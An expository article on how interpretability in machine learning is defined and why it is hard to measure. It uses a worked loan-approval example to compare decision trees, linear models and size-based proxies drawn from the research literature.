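# Interpretability as human understandability, and why it is hard to measure

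## Models a person can follow, and the rule that smaller is clearer

In machine learning, interpretability is the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human can understand. This definition comes from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, and much of the field has adopted it. People want interpretable models mostly for practical reasons. A doctor or loan officer who can see how a model arrives at its output may catch its mistakes, and an auditor can check whether it treats some groups worse than others. Interpretability is hard to measure because whether a model is understandable depends partly on who is trying to understand it. For decades, researchers mostly avoided this problem by measuring the model's size instead.

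A model here is a procedure that turns features (input variables such as age or income) into a prediction or decision. A programmer chooses the procedure's general form, such as a tree of questions or a weighted sum, and a training algorithm fills in the details so that the outputs match a collection of past cases as closely as possible. Models of the same form make up a model class. After training, the model is a fixed set of questions or numbers that anyone with the inputs can apply.

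### One loan application, two models

Suppose a bank has records of old loans, with three features for each borrower: yearly income, existing debt and the number of payments missed in the past two years. From these records it trains two models to decide on new applications. One is a decision tree with three questions:

1. Has the applicant missed two or more payments? If yes, refuse the loan. If no, go to question 2.
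2. Is the applicant's income at least 40,000? If yes, approve the loan. If no, go to question 3.
3. Is the applicant's debt below 5,000? If yes, approve the loan. If no, refuse it.

The other is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number (a coefficient) and adds up the results. With income and debt in thousands, it reads:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments

The bank approves the loan if the score is 10 or more.

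Suppose an applicant has an income of 32,000, a debt of 8,000 and one missed payment. In the tree, one missed payment leads to question 2, an income below 40,000 leads to question 3, and a debt of 8,000 is too high, so the output is a refusal. In the linear model, her score is 32 − 16 − 10 = 6, which is below 10, so the output is also a refusal. Following each step from input to output is called tracing a prediction, and it takes less than a minute for either model.

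A person with the two models on paper can also work out, without a computer, what the applicant would have to change to get the loan. If she paid off 2,000 of her debt, her linear score would rise to exactly 10 and she would get it. The tree would still lead to a refusal, because her remaining debt of 6,000 is not below 5,000. So the two models give her the same result now but require different changes. Simulatability is the usual word for how well a person can work out a model's output in this way.

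A person cannot, in practice, follow a neural network this way. The network consists of successive layers of small computing elements called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own coefficients, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A person could in principle trace this arithmetic, but if the network had ten million coefficients, each used once, doing one multiplication a second would take nearly four months, day and night, for a single applicant. Even then, the work would explain little, because most of the intermediate numbers in a network correspond to nothing a loan officer has a word for, whereas every step in the loan tree refers to income, debt or missed payments.

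In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field's open problems, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) call a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to understand. They also use the term when the owner keeps the formula secret, even if the formula is simple.

### Whole models, single predictions and post-hoc explanations

People who say they understand a model can mean that they can follow the whole model or only that they can follow a single decision. Most readers could hold the whole loan tree in mind and say what it would do with any applicant. Nobody could do that with a tree ten levels deep, which can contain 1,023 questions, but each applicant faces at most ten of them, so a single refusal is still easy to follow. The same is true of nearest-neighbour models. Such a model stores the past borrowers, finds the few who most resemble the new applicant and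 outputs the most common outcome among them. A loan officer can look at those few borrowers and see where the decision came from, but he would have to go through the entire store to know how the model treats everyone else.

When people can follow neither the model nor the prediction, they often turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The method might slightly change the inputs of a neural network, record how the output moves, and attribute a loan refusal mostly to debt. This explanation may be clear but wrong, because it is separate from the network. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, whether or not people find it clear. The loan tree avoids this problem because the tree itself is the calculation that produces the decision.

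Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary formula used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its results influence bail, sentencing and parole. The news organisation ProPublica used an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not account for. Rudin and colleagues reject this inference because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. But they write that it is still unclear how COMPAS depends on race, and that COMPAS seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree with a couple of variables, although it can require more than 130 variables. For tabular data, they generally prefer a model whose full calculations a human can understand to one that people can follow only in part, or only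 one prediction at a time.

### From an expert's description to a count of nodes

The computer scientist Ryszard Michalski set an early standard for clear models in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), where he treated learning from examples as a search through possible symbolic descriptions. Under his "comprehensibility postulate", the resulting descriptions should resemble, in meaning and structure, those a human expert might produce from the same observations. A reader should be able to take in each component as a single chunk of information and put it directly into natural language. In a later chapter on data exploration, Michalski and Kaufman again asked for descriptions close to an expert's, calling this the "principle of comprehensibility".

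The loan tree passes this test easily, since a loan officer could have written its three questions. But the postulate doesn't produce a number, so we can't use it to decide which of two trees is clearer when an expert might plausibly have produced either.

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed something closer to a measurement. His most demanding criterion, which he called "ultra-strong", required a learning program to teach its result to a human, who then had to perform better than someone who had studied only the training data. The criterion's merit is that it tests people directly, but this also makes it impractical to use during training. A training algorithm may compare many thousands of candidate trees, and each one would have to be taught to human students.

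What the algorithm can do is count. In a tree it can count the nodes, meaning the questions and the final outcomes together, so that the loan tree has seven. In a set of if-then rules it can count the rules, and in a linear model the coefficients that differ from zero, of which the loan model has three. A quantity of this sort, which a computer can calculate without human subjects and which stands in for understandability, is a proxy. It fits directly into training. Rudin and colleagues write the general recipe as the search for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

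average error on the training data + C × penalty for lack of interpretability

The constant C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for clarity. Each further question adds two nodes to a tree, so if the penalty is the number of nodes and C is 0.01, a question has to lower the error rate by more than two percentage points to be worth including. Designers of linear models often use a related penalty called LASSO, which grows with the absolute size of the coefficients and pushes many of them to exactly zero.

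While designing a survey on how well people understand decision trees, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) observed that most algorithms for learning comprehensible models guided their search by size instead of comprehensibility, which the researchers described as ill-defined. Preferring small models also often improves accuracy, because a large model can fit accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases. A penalty on size could therefore serve both accuracy and comprehensibility, provided that smaller models really were clearer.

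### Doubts about size

Alex Freitas, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, questioned that proviso in a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*, which discussed the drawbacks of using model size as the only criterion of comprehensibility. The loan tree can illustrate the difficulty. If the two outcomes of question 3 were swapped, applicants who reached it with debts below 5,000 would be refused and the rest would get the loan. The tree would still have seven nodes, so a measure based on size would rate it the same as the original, and it would be just as quick to trace, but it would baffle a loan officer. Freitas recommended monotonicity constraints, which require an output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Under such a constraint, a higher debt could never turn a refusal into an approval, so training would rule out the swapped tree.

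There was also evidence against size as a measure of comprehensibility. According to Piltaver and colleagues, several user surveys had already shown that simple measures of complexity correspond poorly to how comprehensible people find a classification tree. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, went further and argued that, other things being equal, a longer explanation may convince people more than a shorter one. They were studying plausibility, which they equate roughly with how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation for a prediction. This differs from whether the user can trace the model. Someone might find a rule with six conditions more convincing than a rule with two and still make more mistakes in applying it, so the argument weakens the case for size as a measure of acceptance more than as a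 measure of effort.

Rudin and colleagues, who design small models themselves, also treat sparsity (having few parts) as only one component of interpretability, whose importance depends on the kind of data. Each column in a table of patients means something, and a model that uses four columns is easier to take in than one that uses forty. But a single pixel in a photograph means nothing, and they ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it looked at only a few pixels.

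Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many authors declared their models interpretable without arguing for it, and that those who did give reasons had quite different properties in mind.

### The rule in a 2026 benchmark

Researchers still judge how understandable a model is by counting its parts. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far. They tested sixteen methods on 216 real-world datasets, of which 137 required predicting a number and 79 required a yes-or-no classification. They kept the models small. For example, they limited ordinary decision trees to six levels, reasoning that deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

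For linear models, they counted the coefficients, treating any below one millionth in absolute value as zero. LASSO left fewer nonzero coefficients than ordinary linear regression. When they added squares, cubes and products of the features before applying LASSO, the number of terms rose sharply and so did accuracy. For trees, they counted nodes and compared the usual training method, which picks one question at a time, with GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree as a whole. The GOSDT trees were much smaller and predicted almost as well, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

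Billa and colleagues describe these counts as "consistent, quantifiable bounds on the cognitive effort" of understanding a model. They ran no trials with people, so they are assuming that more nodes take more effort to understand, which is reasonable when two trees differ greatly in size. Even among linear models, they note that a term that multiplies two features together is harder to interpret than a term with one feature, but each adds one to the count.

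Across model classes they decline to compare interpretability at all, for several reasons:

- Understanding in the full sense depends on human judgements, which are subjective, lack any consensus and are nearly impossible to standardise across models of different form.
- The counts belong to particular forms. A nearest-neighbour model has no nodes and no coefficients, and a formula has no stored borrowers.
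- An earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues did apply common criteria to different classes, and it ranked decision trees low on interpretability, a result that Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

The two loan models raise the same problem on a small scale. The first has seven nodes and the linear model has three coefficients, but this does not mean that the linear model is more than twice as clear.

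Billa and colleagues sort their methods by type, using a scheme partly taken from Lipton. Trees and short formulas count as simulatable, because a person can inspect the entire model and calculate its output. Linear models count as decomposable, because each coefficient has its own meaning. Nearest-neighbour models have "algorithmic transparency", meaning that a person can examine the mathematical process from input to output. The scheme does not rank these types.

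The gap matters most when accuracy doesn't settle which model to use. On problems that required predicting a number, the two strongest methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature (and sometimes for a pair of features), and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Billa and colleagues compared their scores directly and found no statistically significant difference. A bank that wanted the clearer method would have to decide for itself whether its staff would rather read a set of curves or work out a formula.

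## How "understandable to a human" became the definition

A count of nodes can measure interpretability only if researchers agree on what interpretability is, and in the mid-2010s they did not. When Lipton reviewed the literature in 2016, he found that few authors had defined the term. He considered whether everyone shared an unwritten definition, or whether the term was ill-defined and claims about interpretable models had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that the term was ill-defined.

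Researchers also had different reasons for wanting interpretable models. Many wanted users to trust the model, but Lipton pointed out that trust can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, an accuracy test is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But if it means being comfortable leaving decisions to the model, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right. Other researchers wanted to find causes in their data or check that decisions were fair, and a model that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

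Lipton saw a common thread in that people ask for interpretability when they care about something besides matching recorded outcomes, which is all that standard training rewards. He described a model that estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, who had died less often in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on the old records would not have revealed this danger, but a doctor who could read the model might have noticed it.

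Lipton found two competing notions of interpretability in the literature, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model itself works, whether as a whole, in its parts or in the way it learns. A system can have one without the other, as Lipton illustrated with the human brain. People can explain their decisions, but nobody can trace how their brains reached them, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. So anyone who calls human decision-makers interpretable must mean that they can give post-hoc explanations. Such explanations can mislead, and Lipton noted that institutions had often attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership when this disguised racial or gender discrimination. He asked researchers to choose a specific definition before claiming that a model was interpretable.

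### A definition from the dictionary

Doshi-Velez similarly argued in *Why Interpretability*, a talk at a 2016 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that wanting interpretability is as vague as wanting "good predictions". People who want good predictions have to specify what kind they need, such as a high average score on new cases or high sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model detects). She proposed dividing interpretability into concrete objectives in the same way and deriving a method of evaluation from each one.

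The talk presented joint work with Been Kim, and their paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), followed a few months later. They took the Merriam-Webster definition of "interpret" and added "to a human", defining interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

In the next sentence they conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They cited the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who had written that researchers were only beginning to study what makes some explanations better than others. Their definition therefore depended on a word they could not define, and they hoped to use data to learn what makes explanations useful. They imagined a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would record how well the method worked for the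 task, such as how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. An algorithm could then search the table for the factors that mattered, which they guessed might include the user's expertise and the time available. They admitted that the table would be expensive, since each cell required an evaluation in a real application.

The "or" in the definition makes it broad. A bank can present a small decision tree to a person as it is, but a neural network needs a separate explanation. The definition therefore covers both notions that Lipton had treated as competing, which may have made it easier for researchers with different aims to adopt.

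### When a problem is incomplete

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think every system had to be interpretable. Ad servers, machines that sort letters by postal code, and systems that keep aircraft from colliding all work without explaining anything. In these cases, either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice enough to trust it.

They argued that the need for interpretability arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people want from the system. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate the uncertainty and account for it. They cannot do the same for the possible failures of a complex system if nobody can list them all. A bank has a similar problem if it wants its loan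 model to be fair but its idea of fairness is too abstract to write into the program. Designers may also leave out something ordinary, such as whether patients will stick to the treatments a clinical system chooses to control their cholesterol.

A training algorithm cannot correct such an omission, because the omission does not affect the score the algorithm optimizes. A person who understands the model may notice the omission. Doshi-Velez and Kim added that a field can sometimes formalize what was left out. Privacy and fairness researchers had formally defined some of their criteria, and had then made progress on them without interpretability.

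By this argument, interpretability is hard to measure because people turn to it when they can't express everything they want as a number. They are therefore unlikely to learn whether they have succeeded from a number calculated from the model alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing whether an explanation helps with whatever the formal problem left out, for example by checking whether people who see it find more errors or discriminate less.

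Rudin and colleagues agree that low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show, do not need an interpretable model, but they are less willing to accept reliability as a substitute for interpretability. They argue that even if self-driving cars were very reliable, it would be a problem if a car's vision system failed, the car crashed and nobody could find out why.

### Three levels of evaluation

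Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, according to whether they involve people and how realistic the task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. To evaluate a system that helps with diagnosis, researchers would have doctors make diagnoses with it. They should also measure how well the doctors do with explanations written by people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim considered an important baseline. This directly tests the system in its intended use, but it takes a lot of experts' time, and a result about doctors and pneumonia may not apply to loan officers.

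A human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but on a simpler task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. Someone who correctly predicts that the loan tree will refuse a reliable borrower has understood the tree. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and name a change to the input that would alter it, such as the applicant paying off 2,000 of her debt to get her loan from the linear model. In a simpler test, people see two explanations and choose the better one.

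A functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy for interpretability instead of testing with people. For example, a researcher might show that a new training algorithm produces sparser models than competing algorithms. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the proxy, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or human experiments would be unethical. The node counts in the 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues are this kind of evaluation, although the user surveys that Piltaver and colleagues cited give little support for using such counts as a proxy.

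Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. Researchers who claim only to have a better way to shrink decision trees can just count nodes, but if they claim that the trees help doctors, they need to test them with doctors.

### Definitions with degrees

In the 2017 definition, interpretability is an ability, which a model might either have or lack. Other researchers defined it as a matter of degree.

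Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) described interpretability as how well a human could understand a decision in its context, or more exactly as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Later authors often credit this definition to Miller, but he credited it to a survey by Biran and Cotton. Miller may have added the idea of degree, since Biran and Cotton, as quoted in *Explain To Decide* (2023), called systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human".

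Miller's survey also suggests that most people understand an event by learning why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. They expect to hear one or two causes selected from many, and rarely want the complete cause. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan may want to know why it refused her and not her neighbour, and a full trace of the calculation could make that answer hard to find. Miller also warned that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to anyone else.

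A year before her paper with Doshi-Velez, Been Kim had used a different definition of interpretability. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) defined it as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions", according to the survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020). Their paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, developed a method that helps people understand a large dataset by showing them typical examples together with examples that the typical ones fail to represent.

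A person can understand a decision without being able to predict it, or the reverse. When a nearest-neighbour model refuses a loan, an officer can look up the similar borrowers whose records caused the refusal, but he could not have predicted it without searching the stored cases. Another officer, after years of working with a neural network, might predict most of its refusals without knowing what causes them. Kim's version, which is about prediction, is easier to test because forward simulation measures it almost directly and researchers can check each answer against the model's output. To score people on Miller's version, which is about understanding causes, a researcher must first know the true cause of the decision, and for a neural network usually nobody does.

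### How surveys adopted the wording

The 2017 definition spread partly through surveys of the field, which often changed it. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) quoted it while reviewing related work but used their own version, in which a system is interpretable if its inner workings are described in a way people can understand. They wrote that the success of a description depends on the user's cognition, knowledge and biases.

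Gilpin and colleagues contrasted interpretability with completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes how a system works. Anyone can give a complete explanation of a neural network by publishing all its coefficients and operations. But ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million coefficients and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image, so the complete explanation would be useless to a reader. They therefore expect explanations to trade completeness against interpretability, and they want researchers to evaluate a method on the full range of its explanations, from the simplest to the most complete.

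Herman warned that people who judge explanations are strongly biased towards simple ones. Researchers who rely on such judgements may build systems that are persuasive instead of transparent. The 2017 definition has the same weakness because it does not require explanations to be faithful to the system.

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, used only half of the same dictionary entry. They define interpretability as presenting properties of a model in terms a human can understand, and treat explanation as a further step that requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a list of the variables that most influenced a prediction is an interpretation. To turn it into an explanation, a scientist has to connect the list to existing knowledge in the field and to the question being studied, which they believe an algorithm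 usually cannot do alone.

Many authors quoted the 2017 definition, but they did not all use "interpretability" in the same way. Li, Xiong and colleagues reported in *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) that the field generally agreed on that definition, although nobody had proposed a mathematical one. They overstated the agreement. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), another survey, had used the definition from Miller and from Biran and Cotton, and *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* had listed four definitions. Rudin and colleagues, also writing in 2021, complained that some of the literature offered definitions they disagreed with.

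### The ability "of the model"

Li and colleagues also added "(of the model)" to the definition, so that interpretability became the model's ability to explain or to present. Under the original wording, the ability could also belong to a separate explanation method, or to the model and the method together. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted human-grounded tests to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether people saw the model itself or a post-hoc account of it.

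The insertion makes interpretability an intrinsic property of the model. Replacing a poor explanation method with a good one gives people a better view of the network but doesn't make the network itself more interpretable. It also becomes natural to compare the interpretability of two models. Li and colleagues consider a model more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) had already made this comparison in very similar words. The comparison adds the idea of degrees to the 2017 definition.

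Researchers still need an explanation method to make this comparison for neural networks, and Li and colleagues insist that they first show the method reveals the model's actual reasons. They cite a test in which researchers randomised some of a network's coefficients and checked whether the explanations changed. A few methods gave the same explanations as before, so those explanations could not have been describing what the network had learned.

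Li and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two image classifiers, both examined with the same trustworthy method. One relies on parts of the object it is meant to recognise, and the other relies on the background. They consider the first more interpretable because its way of deciding is closer to human understanding. But this comparison seems to measure whether the model's reasons resemble ours. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them is quite easy to understand, and someone who understands it will know not to use it for boats on land.

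Even with the insertion, the definition still depends on a human. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "understandable to a human" is subjective. Two loan officers will count the same seven nodes in the loan tree, but one may find the tree much easier to understand than the other does. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, moves even further from treating interpretability as a property of the model. It reports that practitioners describe interpretability as the outcome of continuing negotiations between people in an organisation.

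### Audiences and black boxes

Other researchers objected to any general definition. In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) considered interpretability on its own "a broad, poorly defined concept". Instead, they defined interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience has chosen. In genomics, they wrote, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, though these interpretations should be consistent.

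One of their examples is a model that estimates the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model is a short list of if-then rules learned from the records of 12,586 patients. If a patient is over 60 and has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), the model estimates the risk at 58.9%. Otherwise the reader goes on to the next rule. The list suits patients and the people who care for them, because they can find the rule that applies and read off the risk. A biologist who wants to know how strokes happen would probably learn less from it.

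Murdoch and colleagues also require two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. A very clear decision tree that predicts badly would satisfy the 2017 definition, but in their view its audience would learn little from it that was true about the world. Their approach does not allow a general ranking of models, because nobody can judge relevance before choosing an audience and a problem.

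Rudin and colleagues also let the definition vary, and they doubt that a single best one exists. They call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand, and these constraints can differ dramatically between domains. They have found it useful to build many candidate models and let domain experts choose between them, because the experts' reasons help to refine what interpretability should mean for that problem.

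But they sharply distinguish interpretable models from black boxes with explanations attached, and complain that surveys lump the two together as "explainable AI". They compare a black box to an estate agent who prices a house without giving a reason. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels a network used, is like an agent who says the price depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how. An interpretable agent would show the calculation, for instance by comparing the roof and backyard with those of similar houses.

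Rudin and colleagues mainly argue that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation as the model instead. When an output looks strange, users cannot easily tell whether the black box or the explanation is at fault. They conclude that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions whenever possible. On this view, the 2017 definition is too permissive, since a black box could qualify as interpretable because of the explanation that comes with it.

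How often "whenever possible" applies depends on whether interpretable models can predict as well as black boxes. Rudin and colleagues believe they generally can, citing tabular data, where most methods reach similar accuracy, and difficult image benchmarks. Lipton was more cautious, worrying that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks, and that doctors' preference for transparent models might hold back improvements in health care. If no model that people can follow is as accurate as a black box for a task, a hospital has to choose between a less accurate model and a black box whose explanation may be wrong.

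## Why the definition gives no common scale

The 2017 definition gives a hospital no way to work out how much interpretability it gains when it gives up some accuracy for a more interpretable model. The definition requires a model to be understandable to a human, but doesn't specify who the human is, what they want to find out, how the model is presented to them, or how long they have to study it. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of measuring and comparing models' interpretability to this requirement, because what people find understandable is subjective.

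How understandable a model is depends on the form in which someone sees it, the reader, the task and the time allowed. Changing just one of these can reverse which of two models is easier to understand, so the definition gives no common scale. Subjectivity alone wouldn't prevent one. Whether a house is affordable depends on the buyer, for example, but every buyer would rank the same houses in the same order because each house has a price.

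### A deep tree and a long sum

Suppose the bank replaces its two small loan models with larger ones. The new decision tree is ten levels deep, so every path passes through ten questions. It has 1,023 questions in total and 1,024 final outcomes, or leaves. The new linear model uses 30 features and has 31 numbers, one coefficient for each feature plus a constant.

| | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
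| Parts in the whole model | 2,047 nodes | 31 numbers |
| Steps to trace one prediction | 10 questions | 30 multiplications and 30 additions |

The linear model is much simpler when measured by size. But a clerk tracing one refusal would finish sooner with the tree, unless each question took her more than six times as long as a multiplication or an addition. Lipton noted that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path through it. He suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates the global complexity of a tree from the local complexity of a single path.

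Suppose we call one model clearer than another only if it has fewer parts and also takes fewer steps to trace. The original loan tree, with seven nodes and at most three questions, is then clearer than both new models, but neither new model is clearer than the other. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order. More careful measurement wouldn't rank the two new models, because the counts in the table are already exact.

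The bank could force a ranking by combining the counts into a single score, with a lower score meaning a clearer model:

score = parts + w × steps

The tree scores 2,047 + 10w and the linear model scores 31 + 60w, so the linear model is clearer when w is below about 40.3 and the tree is clearer when w is above it. If every part and every step takes the same effort, w is the number of predictions a person traces for each time she reads the whole model. That number depends on her task and can't be determined from the two models. An auditor who reads the model once and checks five cases should prefer the linear model, while a clerk who reads it once and explains a hundred refusals should prefer the tree.

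Researchers who have put different model classes on one scale have had to make such choices. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) reports a "model size" that counts coefficients in linear models, leaves in trees and rules in rule sets. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes "decision complexity", which is meant to be general enough for all model classes and counts features in linear models and all nodes in trees. The original loan tree, with four leaves and seven nodes, is therefore simpler than a five-feature linear model by the 2014 measure but more complex by the 2022 one.

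The two measures also treat black boxes differently. For example, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel classifies a new case by its similarity to certain stored training cases. The 2022 measure counts these stored cases. The 2014 paper instead reports the number of features "for completeness", explaining that size has nothing to do with interpretability for such models.

*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* adds up the nodes of all the trees in a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many trees. A forest of a hundred trees with seven nodes each would score 700, about a third of the deep tree's score at the bank. But to trace a single prediction through the forest, a person has to follow a hundred paths, one in each tree.

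A count can also miss differences between models of the same class. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats a model as the result of a series of simple steps and scores it by the number of steps, which for a linear model is the number of nonzero coefficients. It calls this measure incomplete because, in its example, a good tree and a bad tree can both be built in three steps, so both score 3.

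### Three senses of transparency

A model's class does not determine whether it is interpretable either, since models of the same class can differ so much in size. Lipton denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. He argued that a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Li and colleagues partly agree. They consider some models fully interpretable "without too much controversy", but all of these are limited in size: models with a limited number of rules, trees of limited depth and sparse linear models.

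A neural network with three inputs, two units in its first layer and a single output unit has eleven coefficients, including a constant for each unit, and tracing a prediction takes fewer than twenty steps. By both counts in the table, it is simpler than the linear model with 30 features, but most people would still hesitate to call it clearer. Lipton's analysis helps explain why by distinguishing three senses of transparency, which can rank the same models differently.

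Simulatability concerns the whole model. In its strictest form, it requires that a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, given the inputs and the coefficients. The small network is more simulatable than the long linear model.

Decomposability requires each part of a model (every input, coefficient and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation. The linear model does better here than the network because each coefficient belongs to a named feature, while the network's intermediate numbers may have no such meaning.

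Even so, a linear model is decomposable only if its features are meaningful. Designers often have to combine and transform the raw data heavily before a linear model can predict as well as a deep network, which can work with data close to its original form. Lipton pointed to a comparison on clinical records in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability. Coefficients can also change with the choice of features. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so its sign doesn't reliably show whether vaccines raise or lower the risk.

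Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is useful to an engineer whose model retrains unattended every night, but it doesn't help a refused applicant understand the decision. Lipton remarked that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

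Some later authors depart from these meanings. Billa and colleagues take the three terms from Lipton but use "algorithmic transparency" for the process that leads from input to output, not for training. They also write that linear models offer the highest degree of transparency, although their scheme does not rank the three senses.

### The form in which people see the model

The same model can be easy or hard to understand depending on how someone presents it. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) warn in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that a linear model's coefficients may be an unreliable guide to how important its features are when the features have different scales. For example, with income and debt in thousands, the original loan model's coefficients are 1 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for missed payments. If the bank entered income and debt in single units of currency, the coefficients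 would become 0.001, −0.002 and −10. The predictions would stay the same, but a reader comparing the coefficients might conclude that debt hardly matters.

A change of display can also change which of the bank's two larger models is easier to understand. Working on paper, a clerk can trace a refusal faster through the tree than through the linear model. But if the bank's software does the arithmetic and lists what each feature added to the applicant's score, with the most damaging first, the clerk can see the main reasons for the refusal in the top three lines. That may take less time than reading through ten questions in the tree.

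Doshi-Velez and Kim listed several properties of explanations that might affect how well people understand them. One is the form of an explanation's basic units, which they called "cognitive chunks". A chunk might be a raw feature, a prototype (a typical example), or a derived feature that means something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases.

The number of chunks matters too, but chunks of different forms may not be comparable. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. Suppose one loan model uses three features, while another compares each applicant with three typical borrowers, each described by 30 features. Both models have three chunks, but the three borrowers involve 90 values. An experienced loan officer might recognise each borrower as a familiar type and easily remember all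 three, while a new employee might see only 90 separate values. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not answer their question, and also asked whether people can handle prototypes and features in similar quantities.

They also suspected that structure matters. An explanation can define a new unit and then use it, as when a bank calls an applicant "overstretched" if their debt is more than half of their income. The definition is one more thing to learn, but it shortens every later question that uses the word, so an explanation with more parts might be easier to follow. Their list also included how the chunks combine, for example whether the output always moves in one direction as a feature increases, and how well people understand uncertainty.

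### Readers, tasks and time

Readers differ in what they already know. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the example of a clinician who groups autism and ADHD as developmental diseases, and so could take in as one chunk what others would have to learn as two. They also suggested that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

The order of the bank's two larger models can reverse from one reader to another. Suppose the tree's ten questions are about financial ratios, while the linear model uses only plain quantities like income and rent. An accountant who knows the ratios can answer the questions in less than a minute, but a clerk who has to look up and calculate each ratio may need longer for them than for the linear model's 60 steps of arithmetic.

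Broniatowski (2021) writes that designers must ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He separates explanations, which describe the mechanism behind an output, from interpretations, which give its meaning for someone making a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation might be that the car's program has detected an irregular fuel flow. For the driver, the interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The mechanic would learn more from the explanation and the driver from the interpretation, so they would rank the two in opposite orders.

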